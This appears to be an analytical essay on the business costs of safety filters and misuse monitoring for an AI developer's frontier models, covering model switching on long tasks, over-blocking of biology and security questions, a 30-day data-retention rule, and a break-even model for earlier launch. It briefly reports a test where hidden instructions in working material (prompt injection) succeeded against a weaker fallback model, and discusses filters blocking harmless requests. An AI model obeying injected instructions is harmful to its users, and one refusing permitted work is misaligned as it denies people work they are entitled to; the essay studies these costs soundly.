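Long tasks give a filter more chances to go wrong. In one test, teams of AI agents had to rebuild a program from its compiled form, which people can run but not easily read. Filters switched the work to a weaker model at least once in 72 percent of the attempts, although that model handled fewer than 1 percent of the steps. If a filter reacts to 1 step in 1,000, a 20-step conversation has a 2 percent chance of triggering it, while a 1,000-step job has a 63 percent chance. Fable 5's filters switched models in fewer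 than 5 percent of sessions at launch, but they could have interrupted a far larger share of the long coding jobs that bring in much of Anthropic's revenue.

Switching to a weaker model is much milder than refusing, but users may notice the drop in quality and blame the model. When Fable 5 returned in July after its suspension, many users thought it had become less capable. According to paddo, a benchmark group repeated its tests and found that the model was unchanged and the filter was passing the hardest tasks to Claude Opus 4.8. A switch can also make the product less secure. In one of Anthropic's tests, attackers hid instructions in material the model was working on, and every successful attack on Fable 5.1 worked on a weaker model that had taken over.

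Some customers did look for alternatives. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). With Fable 5.1, Anthropic promised 85 percent fewer interventions on biology and medical questions, and about 60 percent fewer on cybersecurity for some users. It also began letting everyone search source code for security flaws, which mostly helps defenders. Anthropic made these changes 12 weeks after Fable 5's launch. Much of the disruption from its broad early filters was therefore temporary.

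Even with filters, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent on Terminal-Bench, compared with 52.3 percent for the less restricted Opus 5. Customers who wanted the best model for such work therefore still had a reason to tolerate the interruptions. Security specialists had no such reason, because Fable 5.1 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, and Anthropic recommends that they use Opus 5 with special permission.

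### Thirty days of customers' data

Monitoring for misuse had a separate drawback. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic kept all customer prompts to its Mythos-class models and all the models' responses, each for 30 days. It said it would use the data only for safety, to catch new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and to reduce false alarms.

According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the rule made no difference to consumers, whose conversations the company already stored. It affected organisations with zero data retention, meaning the provider doesn't keep their requests or the answers. These organisations tend to have sensitive information. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports their complaints that the rule made it hard to use Anthropic's best models for sensitive work.

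In *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*, Constellation Research calls the rule "a big unforced error" because OpenAI and other rivals still offered zero retention. It also quotes Aaron Levie, head of the online storage company Box, predicting that Anthropic would change its mind because "they'll see it in the revenue".

Anthropic relaxed its data retention rule 84 days after it took effect. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a system that keeps monitoring data in cloud storage controlled by the customer. The company had worked on it with more than 100 customers in industries including finance, healthcare and law. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and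 Fable model use* (2026) reported on 23 November that business customers could now keep their requests and the answers on their own servers.

The rule almost certainly put off some buyers, since Anthropic is unlikely to have built a new system with 100 customers to satisfy a few complaints. I found no figure for the lost sales. Levie was guessing, and the slowdown in Anthropic's revenue growth that summer had other likely causes, including competition from OpenAI. Organisations that rejected the rule could keep using Anthropic's other models on the old terms, so Anthropic may have lost only part of their spending.

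### When does an earlier launch make up for lost use?

Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March but won't release it without a filter. Its current filter works but sometimes blocks harmless requests. Without that filter, the company would have to wait until 1 May for one that never blocks harmless requests. Either way, a new model replaces this one the following March. If no harmless requests were blocked, customers would send the model 1 million requests a month.

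| Use lost to false alarms | Requests if launched on 1 March | Requests if launched on 1 May | Effect of the early launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.4 million | 10 million | 1.4 million more |
| 17% | 10 million | 10 million | About even |
| 25% | 9 million | 10 million | 1 million fewer |

The company breaks even when the share of use lost equals the months gained divided by the months on sale with the early launch. Here that is 2/12, or about 17 percent. By the same formula, if false alarms block 5 percent of use over 12 months, the filter has to bring the launch forward by at least 0.6 months, or 18 days, to make up for the loss.

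Fable 5 probably passed this test. It was Anthropic's newest model of its kind for 12 weeks before Fable 5.1 replaced it. Even if Anthropic had lost all of the 5 percent of sessions that switched to a weaker model, the loss over those 12 weeks would equal about four days of use, while the improved filters plausibly brought the launch forward by one to eight weeks. The loss could be larger than 5 percent, because a security team that triggers the filter every day may move all its work to a rival, including work the filter never affected. If Anthropic would have launched just as early without the filters, they gained no time to offset any loss.

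Growth makes the test harder to pass. If use in the invented example grows by 10 percent a month, March and April account for only about 10 percent of the year's requests, so the break-even loss falls from 17 to 10 percent. The test is easier to pass if the company fixes its filter after three months and the customers come back, because a 5 percent loss then adds up to less than five days of use.

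Customers who tire of one company's refusals can switch to a rival, so refusals reduce AI use across the industry only when people give up on AI or use it less. Only that loss should be weighed against the months that the filters saved. If every model had to follow the same refusal rules, customers could no longer avoid them by switching, and Kireyev and Vitorino estimated that the market could shift towards the big proprietary companies.
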